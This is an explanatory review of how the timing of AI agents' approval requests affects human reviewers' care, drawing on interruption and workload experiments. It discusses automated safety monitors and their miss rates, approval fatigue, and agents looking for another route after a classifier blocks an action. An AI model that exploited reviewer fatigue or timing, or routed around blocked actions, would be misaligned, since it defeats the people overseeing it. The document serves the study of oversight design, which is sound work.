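# How the Timing of an AI Agent's Approval Requests Affects the Care of Human Review

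## What an approval request is and what its timing can change

An approval request is a message in which an AI agent asks a person, the reviewer, to allow or refuse an action before the agent carries it out. The action might be deleting a folder, paying an invoice or sending an email. In coding tools, the request is a permission prompt, a dialog that shows a command with yes and no options. Often the reviewer gave the agent its task and has since turned to other work, so the request interrupts them and they give it only the attention they can spare.

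*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as a system that plans and acts on its own to reach a user's goals, using tools and interacting with its environment. Software that only completes a line of code as the programmer types doesn't count. An agent is built around an AI model, which can only propose a step, such as a command to run. The harness, the software around the model, runs it. A pause therefore has to happen in the harness, which also controls when a person hears about the proposed action.

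### How an agent stops and waits

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes the usual sequence for an approval request. The developer marks a tool as needing approval, such as one that cancels customer orders. When the model calls that tool, the harness records an interruption instead of executing the call, and returns the pending item with the run's saved state. A person approves or rejects the item, and the harness resumes the run from that state. The person doesn't have to answer quickly, because the developer can store the state and resume the run much later. The approval gate in Cloudflare's *human in the loop* can hold a workflow for months without keeping the agent running. A person may therefore see a request long after the agent first needed permission.

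A blocking request stops the agent until someone answers, while a non-blocking request lets it continue with other parts of the task. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, asks some clarifying questions without blocking. According to Toolnavs, a third-party site that summarised the release notes for version 2.4, the agent can keep reading files, changing code and running commands until the answer arrives. This saves time, but if the agent builds on a guess and the answer is no, somebody has to undo the work.

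Clarifying questions and approval requests both need a rule for what happens when nobody answers. In the Cursor forum thread *Problem with cursor skipping the questions*, a user asked about questions that the software marked as skipped after a long idle wait, and a reply described a fix that keeps them pending. This fault is a nuisance with a clarifying question, but with an approval request it would let a reviewer's absence count as consent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly calls for agents to resume only on an explicit, recorded decision.

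### The moments available

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has settings for most of the points at which an agent could request approval, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains. Before the task starts, a user can write rules that allow particular tools, block them, or require the agent to ask before using them. In plan mode, the agent researches the job and writes a plan, and the harness normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Another mode lets the agent edit files in the working directory without asking, for users who prefer to review the changes afterwards.

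A task can include planned checkpoints between the plan and the end, where a person checks the work so far. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes such an arrangement in Devin, another coding agent, where the user reviews the plan first and the finished code changes later. A late check is fine for an edit that the user can reverse, but not for a payment or an email that has already gone out.

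Approval requests can be triggered by something other than a setting. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) distinguishes checkpoints that the designer fixes in the specification, requests that an agent raises when it is uncertain, and reviews that the coordinating software starts when it detects unusual behaviour or rising cost. An agent that raises its own requests influences when they arrive.

Less is known about how people divide their attention among these moments. Dhanorkar and her colleagues, who work at Microsoft, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, twelve of them also from Microsoft. The developers set limits in advance, planned jointly with the agent and reviewed the finished work, but they rarely watched the agent while it ran. The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave it small tasks that finished quickly. The sample is small and unusual,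 but if the pattern holds more widely, a request in the middle of a run will typically reach somebody who has not been following and who must work out what the agent was doing before judging whether the next step makes sense.

### The work, the judgement and the delay

First, timing can affect the primary task, the work the person is doing when the request arrives. An interruption delays that work and can cause errors. Researchers often measure the resumption lag, the time between the end of the interruption and the person's first action back on the primary task.

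Timing can also change how well the reviewer judges the request and how long the agent waits. On its alignment blog, OpenAI writes that a team of expert agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for permission to fetch a web page. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users could not start a large task and walk away under the product's original default, which asked for approval before every file write and shell command.

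Holding requests until a convenient moment interrupts the reviewer less but delays the agent more. Suppose a reviewer reaches a convenient stopping point every 15 minutes, and the harness holds each request until then. Requests that arise at random moments wait seven and a half minutes on average. If the agent needs a dozen separate approvals and each one blocks it, the task takes about an hour and a half longer. Showing each request immediately removes most of that delay but interrupts the reviewer twelve times.

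Most research on interruptions measures how long the primary task takes, how many mistakes people make in it and how annoyed they are. Human oversight depends on how well the reviewer judges the request, though only some experiments, such as those with security messages, have measured how people respond to the interrupting message itself. A reviewer may answer carelessly even when a request barely disrupts their work, or carefully when it ruins ten minutes of concentration. Findings about the primary task are therefore evidence about oversight only if performance on that task is correlated with the quality of review, which has to be tested separately.

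### How to tell careful review from careless review

Two rates describe the quality of a reviewer's decisions. The detection rate is the share of harmful or unwanted actions the reviewer refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of acceptable actions the reviewer refuses. A good reviewer has a high detection rate and a low false refusal rate. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a reviewer can detect every harmful action by refusing everything or avoid every false refusal by approving everything.

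The approval rate is much easier to collect than either, because nobody has to establish which requests were harmful. It is also a poor substitute. Take 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and four imaginary reviewers:

| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused (of 10) | Acceptable requests refused (of 990) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Never looks | 0 | 0 | 100% |
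| Refuses ten requests, all the wrong ones | 0 | 10 | 99% |
| Catches half the harmful ones, refuses 2% of the rest | 5 | 20 | 97.5% |

The approval rates of the perfect reviewer and the one who never looks differ by one percentage point. The reviewer who refuses only harmless requests has the same approval rate as the perfect reviewer. The reviewer with the lowest approval rate looks like the strictest of the four but lets half the harm through.

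If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false refusal rate, the approval rate is 1 − *pD* − (1 − *p*)*F*. With *p* at 1%, raising detection from 0 to 100% changes the approval rate by one point, and so does a change of about one point in false refusals. When harmful requests are rare, the approval rate therefore mostly reflects how often people refuse harmless ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate for permission prompts. Either attentive or inattentive users could produce that rate, and only a count of caught and missed harmful actions would show which did.

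*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a problem in signal detection theory, the standard account of how people tell a signal from noise. The theory separates how well a reviewer can tell bad requests from good ones, called sensitivity, from how much evidence the reviewer wants before refusing, called the criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same scheme to AI models that check other AI models' work. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is *z*(*D*) − *z*(*F*), where *D* is the proportion of harmful actions the reviewer detects, *F* is the proportion of acceptable actions the reviewer wrongly refuses, and *z* converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. A reviewer who detects 80% of harmful actions and wrongly refuses 5% of acceptable ones has a *d′* of about 2.5. A reviewer who detects 50% and wrongly refuses 0.65%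 has about the same *d′*, and so tells the two kinds apart equally well, but is much more inclined to approve requests.

A badly timed request could lower sensitivity by leaving the reviewer too little capacity to understand the command. It could also move the criterion, if the reviewer understands the command well enough but clicks yes to get back to work. Lower sensitivity calls for a calmer moment or a clearer prompt, while anything that makes refusing easier may help with a shifted criterion.

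Automated reviewers face the same trade-off. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of acceptable actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When a slower second check reviewed the actions the filter had flagged, wrongful blocks fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%.

### Why the moment might matter

A breakpoint is a point in a task where one step has ended and the next has not begun. A programmer who has just seen a test pass and hasn't yet opened the next file is at a breakpoint. People have less to hold in mind at a breakpoint, so an interruption should do less harm there than in the middle of an edit.

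Dual-task interference is the loss of performance when two tasks compete for the same limited mental capacity. A reviewer who keeps a half-finished calculation in memory has less capacity left to judge a shell command with six options. The interference can hurt the calculation as well as the judgement of the command.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. A reviewer looks less carefully at the hundredth identical dialog than at the first, even when rested and free of other work. If 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, a reviewer sees on average 99 harmless requests for each harmful one, which strongly trains the reviewer not to look.

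Approval fatigue is the decline in attention to approval requests as their number grows. Habituation, tiredness and impatience probably contribute to it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that an agent's user has to pursue their own goal while also checking the accuracy, safety and likely consequences of the agent's actions.

Breakpoints and dual-task interference concern the moment when a request appears, while habituation and approval fatigue concern its place in a series of requests. Holding every request until a breakpoint might improve the timing of each one without reducing their number, or it might let twelve prompts build up that the reviewer then clears all at once.

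Careless approvals also have causes other than timing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and file systems and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched to approving everything automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. A request to run a Python setup script looks routine whenever it arrives, and approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

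### When current products ask

Wang and colleagues surveyed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins, with data up to April 2026. Fifteen of the 21 products used runtime approval, their term for pausing the agent so a person can decide. They relied on public documentation for the products, so they would have missed anything the companies had not described. The products differ most in what triggers a request, and several combine triggers. In the table below, a sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach.

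| What triggers the request | Examples in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Every action | Claude Code's default at the time; Gemini CLI in restricted mode |
| An action that would cross the sandbox boundary | Codex; GitHub Copilot's agent mode; Claude Code with its sandbox on |
| Estimated risk above a threshold | Cursor |
| A match with a list of dangerous commands | Claude Code's blocklist |
| The user's own rules | Copilot CLI; Claude Code's permission tiers |
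| The agent's confidence falling below a threshold | Microsoft Agent Framework |

All of these depend on the action, on rules about actions or on the agent's confidence, rather than on what the reviewer is doing at the time. Wang and colleagues, however, suggest research into software that would estimate a user's mental load from response times and usage patterns, and show security decisions when the user has capacity for them.

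The products instead ask less often. The most common method is an "always allow" button, which exempts all future actions of the same kind. Wang and colleagues think this button has the worst long-term effect on security, since each click widens what the agent may do and little ever narrows it again. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and not a lasting preference, which is another problem with treating such clicks as instructions.

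Sandboxes need fewer prompts because the agent can act freely inside fixed limits. The survey quotes Anthropic's figure of an 84% reduction. This approach depends on somebody having set the limits correctly. Other products ask for one approval of a whole plan or session, and some offer a mode that skips approval altogether. Among research systems, Wang and colleagues single out RTBAS, which asks only about actions it rates as risky. In controlled experiments, it stopped all targeted attacks with a 2% loss in the agent's usefulness. They say that no product has adopted this kind of screening, which seems slightly inconsistent with their own entry for Cursor.

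The survey's statement that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe is already out of date. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a comparable option in Codex, in which a separate reviewer agent answers eligible requests at the sandbox boundary. People still get some requests. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another route, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The request then comes after a long period without any, from an agent that has just had several actions blocked.

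## Experiments on interrupting people at task boundaries

In 1986 Miyata and Norman proposed that interruptions do less harm at breakpoints. Brian Bailey of the University of Illinois and several colleagues tested this idea in the 2000s. In their experiments, a window interrupted people working at a computer, and they had to deal with it before continuing. A permission prompt can interrupt a reviewer in much the same way, though none of these experiments used one.

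### Between tasks or in the middle of one

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, divided 50 people into two equal groups. Everyone completed 18 tasks of about 30 seconds each, such as adding four-digit numbers, counting a given word in a table, answering questions about a short passage and filling in a registration form. Twelve times, a window appeared in which they had to choose a headline for a news summary or decide how to trade a stock in response to company news. The only difference between the groups was that one got the window about halfway through a task and the other got it on clicking "finished".

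In the mid-task group, people took 3% to 27% longer on tasks interrupted by the window than on uninterrupted tasks, not counting the time they spent on the window. Addition went from 31.5 to 39.1 seconds, while form-filling barely changed. In the other group, the window had no significant effect on task time. The paper's abstract presents the 3% to 27% as a difference between the two groups, but the groups' times did not differ significantly when compared directly. Bailey and Konstan think large individual differences in speed hid a difference between the groups.

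People in the mid-task group made about two errors in every ten tasks, compared with one in the other group, but they made no more errors on interrupted tasks than on uninterrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people who expected a window at any moment kept some attention free for it. If they are right, an agent that might ask for approval at any time could make its user less accurate even when it isn't asking.

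The mid-task group also found the interruptions more annoying, rating them 11.4 on average on a scale from 1 to 25, compared with 7.3 in the other group. Anxiety rose by 11.7 points in the mid-task group and 6.3 in the other, on a standard questionnaire scored from 20 to 80.

Interrupting people between tasks reduced their annoyance but did not remove it. They disliked the window more when they had just finished a harder task, and one participant wanted a break before dealing with it. Bailey and Konstan suspect that some mental activity from a task continues after it ends. If so, a short pause before the window appeared might have helped.

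### Splitting a task into coarse and fine units

Those 30-second tasks had obvious ends, but most work consists of tasks inside larger tasks. *If Not Now, When?* (Adamczyk and Bailey, 2004) used a method from research on how people perceive events. Twenty-five people watched screen recordings of computer tasks twice, first marking the coarse breakpoints, which separate large units of the task, and then the fine ones, which separate the small steps inside those units. In a sample recording of someone checking email, opening a message was a coarse unit that contained finer ones, such as scrolling through the text and selecting part of it. Agreement among the observers ranged from 60% to 80%.

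Adamczyk and Bailey predicted that the best moments for an interruption would fall between units that most observers had identified, and the worst would fall inside small units on which observers disagreed. They chose a best and a worst moment for each of three tasks:

- **Editing a document:** just after completing a correction, or while making one.
- **Summarising a news clip:** after writing the summary but before saving it, or while watching the clip.
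- **Finding a professor's publication online:** after copying the citation but before saving it, or while searching the list of publications.

Sixteen people did four versions of each task and were interrupted at the best moment, the worst moment, a random moment or not at all. An experimenter watched their screens remotely and sent each interruption by hand. Each interruption filled the screen with the opening paragraph of a news story and three possible titles.

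Timing had no significant effect on how long the task took, how long people spent on the interruption or how quickly they resumed work. The software logged events only to the nearest second, so it could have missed small differences in resumption time. The researchers did not measure errors.

Timing did affect how people felt. Annoyance was 56% higher at the worst moments than at the best, and frustration was 49% higher. Participants also rated the interrupting application 43% more respectful of their task at the best moments than at the worst. The advantage of the best moments over random ones was less certain, and was statistically significant only for time pressure.

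Some of the harm at the worst moments had little to do with mental capacity. During the news clip, the interruption covered the picture while the narration continued, and many participants turned the sound down until they had finished answering. The ratings of respect may still matter for approval requests, because a reviewer who dislikes an agent's prompts might switch them off. Adamczyk and Bailey cite earlier work suggesting that people stop using applications that seem disrespectful and make less use of the information those applications provide.

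### Measuring mental workload through the pupil

Observers can show where people perceive boundaries, but not how hard someone is thinking at each one. Under steady lighting, pupils widen slightly as mental effort increases. *Task-Evoked Pupillary Response to Mental Workload in Human-Computer Interaction* (Iqbal, Zheng and Bailey) investigated this response as a measure of workload in computer tasks. *Towards an Index of Opportunity* (Iqbal, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2005) then recorded the pupils of 12 people while they planned a route and edited a document. *Understanding Changes in Mental Workload during Execution of Goal-Directed Tasks* (Bailey and Iqbal, 2008) revised the analysis and added 12 people who sorted email.

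Their method produces a workload-aligned task model, which is a diagram of a task with a measurement of mental effort at each step and boundary. It has four stages:

1. Split the overall goal into smaller goals, and keep splitting until no observable or meaningful smaller step remains.
2. Give each boundary a level, which is one plus the depth of the smallest unit containing both neighbouring steps. The whole task has a depth of zero, so level 1 boundaries separate its largest parts.
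3. Measure the pupil 250 times a second and calculate 100 × (*P* − *P*₀) / *P*₀, where *P* is its current size and *P*₀ its size while the person looked at a blank screen before starting.
4. Match the measurements to the steps using a video of the screen. The 2008 analysis shifted the pupil data by half a second because pupils respond late. It then compared the average at each boundary with the average during the last small step before it.

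The document in the editing task had three comments. The first asked for one spelling correction, the second for two, and the third for a rewrite of an ungrammatical sentence. After making these changes, the person saved the file in a given folder under a given name. At the top level, the task divides into editing and saving. Editing has a part for each comment, with steps such as reading the comment, finding the text, placing the cursor and typing. The table marks four of the boundaries between parts and gives the pupil measurements from 2008.

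| Moment in the editing task | Breakpoint | Pupil size above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All corrections finished, saving not begun | Coarse, level 1 | 7.8% |
| Second correction finished, third not begun | Coarse, level 2 | 4.4%, the lowest at any boundary |
| File menu selected, Save not yet selected | Fine, level 3 | 15.0%, the highest at any boundary |
| Cursor placed, typing not begun | Fine, inside a correction | About 9%, the average for levels 3 and 4 |

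Workload fell about four percentage points more at level 1 boundaries than at level 4 boundaries. Bailey and Iqbal found no significant drop in this task when they pooled all the boundaries, but they found a drop of 1.3 points when they left out the lowest level. In route planning, workload also fell more at larger boundaries, with no detectable drop at the smallest.

Their explanation is that people release mental resources when they finish a step and take a moment to commit them to the next. Finishing a larger unit releases more. After completing a correction, a person can forget the comment, the place in the text and the intended wording, but someone who has only placed the cursor still needs the wording, so that boundary releases little. Even the larger breaks are short. Boundaries in the editing task lasted about half a second on average, and those at level 1 about 1.1 seconds.

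A boundary's size predicts workload only roughly. Workload was lowest before the third correction, not before the larger switch from editing to saving. Bailey and Iqbal suggest that people may hold information across some boundaries or prepare early for the next step, and saving required participants to recall a folder and a file name. The levels also depend on how the analyst groups the steps. If the analyst removed "edit document" as a unit, the three corrections would move up to level 1. There is no known technique for checking which grouping is right.

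Iqbal and colleagues turned the pupil measurements into an index that software could use. Most readings fell between 4% below baseline and 26% above it, a span of 30 points. They divided this span by 1.5 points, a low estimate of the average drop at a boundary, to get a scale of 20 steps. A score of 20 marks the best moment to interrupt. On this scale, the gap before the third correction would score about 14, and the gap between the File menu and Save about 7.

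### Interrupting at the easiest and hardest boundaries

In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments* (2005), Iqbal and Bailey tested whether interruptions do less harm when workload is lower. Twelve people planned routes, edited documents and sorted email, and the interruption was again a news story that needed a title. The researchers used the first version of the pupil analysis to choose the boundaries with the lowest and highest workload, so even their "worst" moments fell between two steps.

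In the editing task, the best moment to interrupt came after the last correction, before the person opened the save menu. The worst came between placing the cursor and typing. In the email task, the best moment came after the person filed a message, and the worst came between selecting a message and dragging it to a folder. In route planning, the worst moment came when the person had just recalled a number and was about to enter it in a table.

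| Average across the three tasks | Best boundary | Worst boundary | Random moment | No interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resumption lag | 2.06 s | 6.69 s | 5.66 s | n/a |
| Annoyance (higher is worse) | 1.69 | 2.07 | 2.35 | 1.26 |
| Respect for the user's task (higher is better) | 3.02 | 1.85 | 2.17 | 4.02 |

People resumed work significantly faster when interrupted at the best boundary than at the worst boundary or a random moment. The differences in annoyance were only borderline significant. People rated interruptions at the best boundary as significantly more respectful than those at the worst, but the difference from a random moment was again borderline. Iqbal and Bailey did not measure errors, so this experiment cannot show whether people also resumed work more accurately.

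Interrupting people at the worst boundaries was no better than interrupting them at random moments, so a system that waits for any gap between two actions might delay its message and gain nothing. The better moments were only a few seconds away on average, so waiting for them seems to have little downside, at least in tasks that last a few minutes.

The 2008 analysis picked out different boundaries from those used in the 2005 experiment. In the editing task, it put the lowest workload in the gap before the last correction rather than at the end of that correction. The 2005 experiment therefore compared easier boundaries with harder ones, but did not necessarily use the easiest.

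### A later test of coarse and fine breakpoints

Powers (2019), in *Examining the Effect of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies*, points out that nobody had tested these revised boundaries. She also objects that the workload studies never defined "low" and "high" workload, and that their pupil measurements did not match what people reported. In the 2005 experiment, the timing of the interruption made no difference to people's ratings of workload. The objection about pupil measurements seems weaker than the others, since people gave one rating for a whole task and could easily have overlooked a half-second dip.

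Powers took breakpoints directly from the structure of the task rather than from pupil measurements. In her experiment, 54 students planned a weekend trip by choosing a rental car, an itinerary and a restaurant. A coarse breakpoint came after the student recorded the price of one car and before they looked up the next. A fine breakpoint came after they reviewed a car's optional extras but before they recorded its price. Each student planned one part of the trip with interruptions at coarse breakpoints, one with interruptions at fine breakpoints and one with none. Half of the students received one pop-up message in each interrupted part, and the other half received three.

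The theory held for resumption lag, which averaged 3.15 seconds after coarse breakpoints and 8.60 seconds after fine ones. This fits the view that people resume more slowly when they have more of the task to recall. Students also reported higher workload when interrupted at fine breakpoints. Their workload ratings when interrupted at coarse breakpoints did not differ significantly from those for uninterrupted work.

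Errors and completion times did not follow the theory. Students made an average of 1.09 errors with coarse interruptions, 0.98 with fine ones and 0.87 with none, and took an average of 661, 681 and 675 seconds respectively. None of these differences was significant, though a saving of five seconds is hard to detect in an 11-minute task. Frustration was highest with fine interruptions, but not significantly higher than with coarse ones.

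The number of messages had no effect on these measures either, perhaps because students learned to ignore them. The messages were about 16 words long and related to the trip, but required no action. One offered a weekday discount, although the trip was at a weekend. Students who received only two messages spent an average of 10.4 seconds on the first and 8.0 on the second. Those who received six also spent less time on the later ones. Reading time fell within a handful of messages, far fewer than the number of prompts in a long coding session.

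### Holding a notification until the next breakpoint

A defer-to-breakpoint system holds a message until the user reaches a suitable boundary. In the early experiments, a person chose when to interrupt, and Iqbal and Bailey note in *Oasis* that it was unclear whether software could do the same. Bailey and Iqbal's 2008 paper describes several possible methods.

Software could compare a user's actions with a stored model of the task and look up how disruptive an interruption would be at each boundary. This suits fixed procedures such as aviation checklists, but somebody has to build the model first. A simpler version would use the rule of thumb that interruptions at larger boundaries are less disruptive. Software could also measure workload live, with an eye tracker in the monitor or a heart-rate sensor in the chair. But this requires extra equipment, and a person's workload can be light even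 when they are halfway through typing a word.

For varied office work, it is more practical to learn the signs of a breakpoint from the user's actions, without identifying the task. In *Understanding and Developing Models for Detecting and Differentiating Breakpoints during Interactive Tasks*, Iqbal and Bailey collected samples of people's computer work, asked observers to mark breakpoints of three sizes, and fitted statistical models linking features of the user's activity to each size. According to the abstract, the models could find breakpoints and tell the sizes apart with reasonably high accuracy.

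A follow-up, *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007), tested such models on new sequences of tasks. They still detected breakpoints reasonably well but distinguished their sizes less accurately than expected, which is a weakness if small breakpoints bring little relief. In a second study, notifications held until a breakpoint caused less frustration than notifications shown immediately, and people reacted to them faster. The best size of breakpoint depended on how relevant the message was to the user's work.

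This might be easier for a coding tool than for a general notification system, because a coding tool can already observe events such as a saved file or a finished test run. None of these studies tested that, and a programmer may still be thinking about a file after saving it.

How long a message has to wait for a boundary depends on the work. In Bailey and Konstan's experiment, moving the window to a boundary delayed it by no more than a few seconds, but the tasks lasted only half a minute. Someone writing a difficult function may take much longer to reach a coarse boundary, and an agent that needs approval may be idle in the meantime. Bailey and Konstan recommend showing urgent messages at the next boundary, holding less urgent ones for a coarser boundary, and setting a time limit on every delay, after which the message appears whatever the user is doing.

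### How well people handled the interrupting task

These experiments provide little evidence on whether people judge the message itself better at a breakpoint. Adamczyk and Bailey asked participants to answer the news question accurately, but reported only how long the participants took. Iqbal and Bailey did not report the accuracy of the answers in their 2005 experiment, and Powers's messages needed no answer.

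Bailey and Konstan didn't count errors on the interrupting tasks because they considered that these had no objectively right answers, but they did record how long people spent on them. People finished these tasks about 15% faster when interrupted in the middle of other work than when interrupted between tasks. The difference was three or four seconds and only marginally significant. Bailey and Konstan attribute it to people's eagerness to get back to their unfinished work. Adamczyk and Bailey found no such difference. The timings don't show whether people also chose worse headlines when they were faster. With an approval request, a reviewer who spends a few seconds less could fail to notice which folder a command will delete.

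Speier and colleagues came closer in 1999 by measuring the quality of decisions, but only in the primary task. Interruptions improved those decisions when workload was low and made them worse when it was high. McFarlane, also in 1999, looked at both the primary task and the interrupting one. He compared interrupting people immediately, at fixed intervals, at moments chosen by software and at moments they chose. No method was best on every measure, though letting people choose generally worked well. Bailey and Konstan report that McFarlane found that interrupting a task that demanded continuous attention harmed performance on both tasks. This supports the worry that a busy reviewer judges a request less well, but it does not show that waiting for a breakpoint would restore the reviewer's judgement. Experiments with security messages test that more directly.

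## The time and errors that follow an interruption

After answering a permission prompt, a reviewer still has to find where they left off in their own work. Researchers measure how long this takes and how often people resume at the wrong point. Much of this research starts from a theory about memory, which also helps explain why interruptions at breakpoints do less harm.

### How a suspended goal fades

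Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton published the memory-for-goals theory in 2002. In their theory, a goal is a memory of something a person means to do, such as renaming a variable in the next function. Each goal has a level of activation, and the person acts on the most active one.

*Task Interruptions*, a research review by Trafton and Monk (2008), explains what changes that level. A goal fades while a person isn't using it. It strengthens again when the person rehearses it, such as by thinking "next I rename the second one", or sees a cue they have linked to it, such as a half-renamed function. The theory holds that people need a cue to recover the older goal after an interruption, because that goal has faded while the goal of dealing with the interruption is still fresh.

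The theory takes its mathematics from ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking. Suppose a person formed a goal *T* seconds ago and has retrieved it *n* times since. Its activation is roughly

ln(*n* / √*T*)

The full equation weights each retrieval by 1/√*t*, where *t* is the number of seconds since that retrieval, and takes the logarithm of the sum. The short version assumes evenly spaced retrievals and drops a constant. Trafton and Monk consider the short version reasonable for periods of up to a few tens of seconds.

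If a programmer has thought about the renaming six times in nine seconds, its activation is ln(6/3), or 0.69. A permission prompt then takes 16 seconds, during which the programmer thinks about the command eight times and about the renaming not at all. The activation of the renaming falls to ln(6/5), or 0.18, while the activation of the goal of judging the command is ln(8/4), or 0.69. Thinking about the renaming four times during the prompt would have kept its activation at 0.69.

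According to this equation, a goal fades quickly at first and then more slowly. In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) found that people resumed tasks more slowly after longer and more demanding interruptions. Trafton and Monk's review adds that each extra second slowed resumption more for interruptions of 3 to 13 seconds than for those of 23 to 58 seconds. Some earlier researchers found that duration made no difference, perhaps because all their interruptions were long.

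In a rival account, Oulasvirta and Saariluoma put more weight on how well people stored the information before the interruption. They interrupted readers with multiplication problems. Readers who had enough time with each sentence remembered the text as well as people who read it without interruption, but those who had to hurry did not. Both accounts imply that the last few seconds before the switch matter.

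### How long people take to resume

Altmann and Trafton (2004), in *Task Interruption*, asked 96 students to plan attacks by simulated tanks, choosing targets and dividing limited fuel and munitions. Ten times in each 20-minute block, a radar task filled the screen for 30 to 45 seconds. The students took 3.8 seconds on average to resume, compared with 1.9 seconds between uninterrupted actions.

The experiment also tested cues. An alert appeared two, four, six or eight seconds before the switch, and the tank display either stayed visible until the switch or went blank. Keeping it visible led to faster resumption with an eight-second warning, with a borderline benefit at six seconds and none at two or four. Altmann and Trafton suggest that people need the longer warnings to find a cue and link it to their goal. But students who could see the display didn't resume faster as the warning grew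 longer. Those with the blank screen seemed to get slower, and the benefit of the display did not differ significantly between warning lengths. The result is therefore better evidence for using cues than for any particular length of warning.

A shorter warning helped people resume a simpler task faster. In *Interruptions in the Tower of London Task*, Hodgetts and Jones (2003) had 19 students rearrange coloured discs on pegs in six planned moves. After the third move, a logic question sometimes replaced the display. The next move took 6.05 seconds when the question appeared without warning, 3.77 seconds when the display froze for three seconds first, and 2.31 seconds when there was no question.

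The pause shortened resumption time by 2.3 seconds but lasted three seconds, so a warning is more useful if people can keep working during it. Hodgetts and Jones recommend letting people continue typing when an alert appears. The students in their study also answered the question faster after the pause, so part of the improvement may have come from a shorter interruption.

In a second experiment, 27 students could click a button to choose when to take the question. They switched immediately 49% of the time and waited until the last possible moment 32% of the time. The choice didn't help them resume faster. Hodgetts and Jones suspect that deciding when to click was an extra burden. A badge that shows three approvals waiting might burden a reviewer in the same way.

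Cues can also help after the interruption, if they are obvious enough. Trafton and Monk describe an experiment in which a large red arrow helped, but a cursor marking the last action made no difference. The arrow's advantage had mostly disappeared by the third 20-minute session. Cades and colleagues found that people got better at resuming if they practised being interrupted, but not if they only practised the primary task. Someone who answers prompts every day may therefore come to resume work more easily after each one.

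### Errors after a few seconds away

A delay of a few seconds after an interruption is often harmless, but resuming at the wrong step may not be. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) studied such errors in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*. They gave 300 students a task whose seven steps followed the letters of the word UNRAVEL. At each step, the student answered a question about a letter and a digit on the screen. At the U step, for example, the question was whether one of them was underlined or in italics, and at the R step it was whether one was red or yellow. Each answer had its own key, so the software could tell which step the student was attempting. The screen did not show which step came next.

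After every six steps on average, a box appeared and the student had to copy a few characters into it.

| | Copying four characters (200 students) | Copying two letters (100 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of interruption | 4.36 s | 2.76 s |
| Wrong step immediately after it | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Wrong step on the next four steps | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The interruptions affected only the first step afterwards. Students still answered whichever question they attempted just as well, but they might do a step at the wrong time. After the longer interruptions, they repeated the step they had just done more often than they skipped the next one, whereas during uninterrupted work they were more likely to skip.

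The shorter interruptions lasted about as long as one step of the task, so fading memory alone cannot explain the errors. Altmann and colleagues propose that attention to the current step keeps the next one active in memory, and that looking away stops this. The other steps are also fresh in memory, so a wrong one can come to mind as fast as the right one. This would explain why students hardly slowed down. Their first step took 0.3 seconds longer than usual after the longer interruptions, and no longer than usual after the shorter ones. A person who has lost their place may therefore not hesitate enough to notice.

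A one-click approval can cause the same kind of error, because it still moves attention away from the task. Suppose a programmer is releasing an update by backing up a database, changing its structure, restarting a server and then checking the logs. Just after the database change, a prompt appears from an agent working on something else. The programmer clicks yes within three seconds, then checks the logs without restarting the server.

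In the experiment with two letters, interruptions raised the error rate by 2.3 percentage points, or one extra wrong step about every 43 interruptions. The increase may well be smaller in programming, where a terminal usually shows the last command. The experimenters also told students who scored above 90% to go faster, which could have increased their errors.

Experience does not necessarily protect people from errors after an interruption. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that Altmann and Hambrick later tested 224 people on a similar task over two sessions. Altmann warns that an experienced nurse who gives medication more quickly will, other things being equal, remember less accurately after an interruption. He adds that experts have probably worked out ways to keep their place.

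### Interruptions in real offices

Participants in these experiments had to return to the primary task at once, but office workers often do something else first. For *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) recorded the computer activity of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks, a total of 2,267 hours. The employees received about four email and three instant-message alerts an hour. They switched to the program that issued the alert within 15 seconds for 41% of the email alerts and 71% of the message alerts.

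After switching, people took an average of about nine and a half minutes to return to any of their suspended programs if the alert was for email, and eight minutes if it was for a message. They then took another 11 to 17 minutes to settle back into the work, which the researchers defined as spending more than 15 seconds in the suspended program. People who opened their email program to read one email often read and answered others.

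The data behind these averages varied widely. The study also had no comparison group without alerts, and some people would have left their work anyway. Everyone Iqbal and Horvitz interviewed said they habitually checked email whether or not an alert had arrived.

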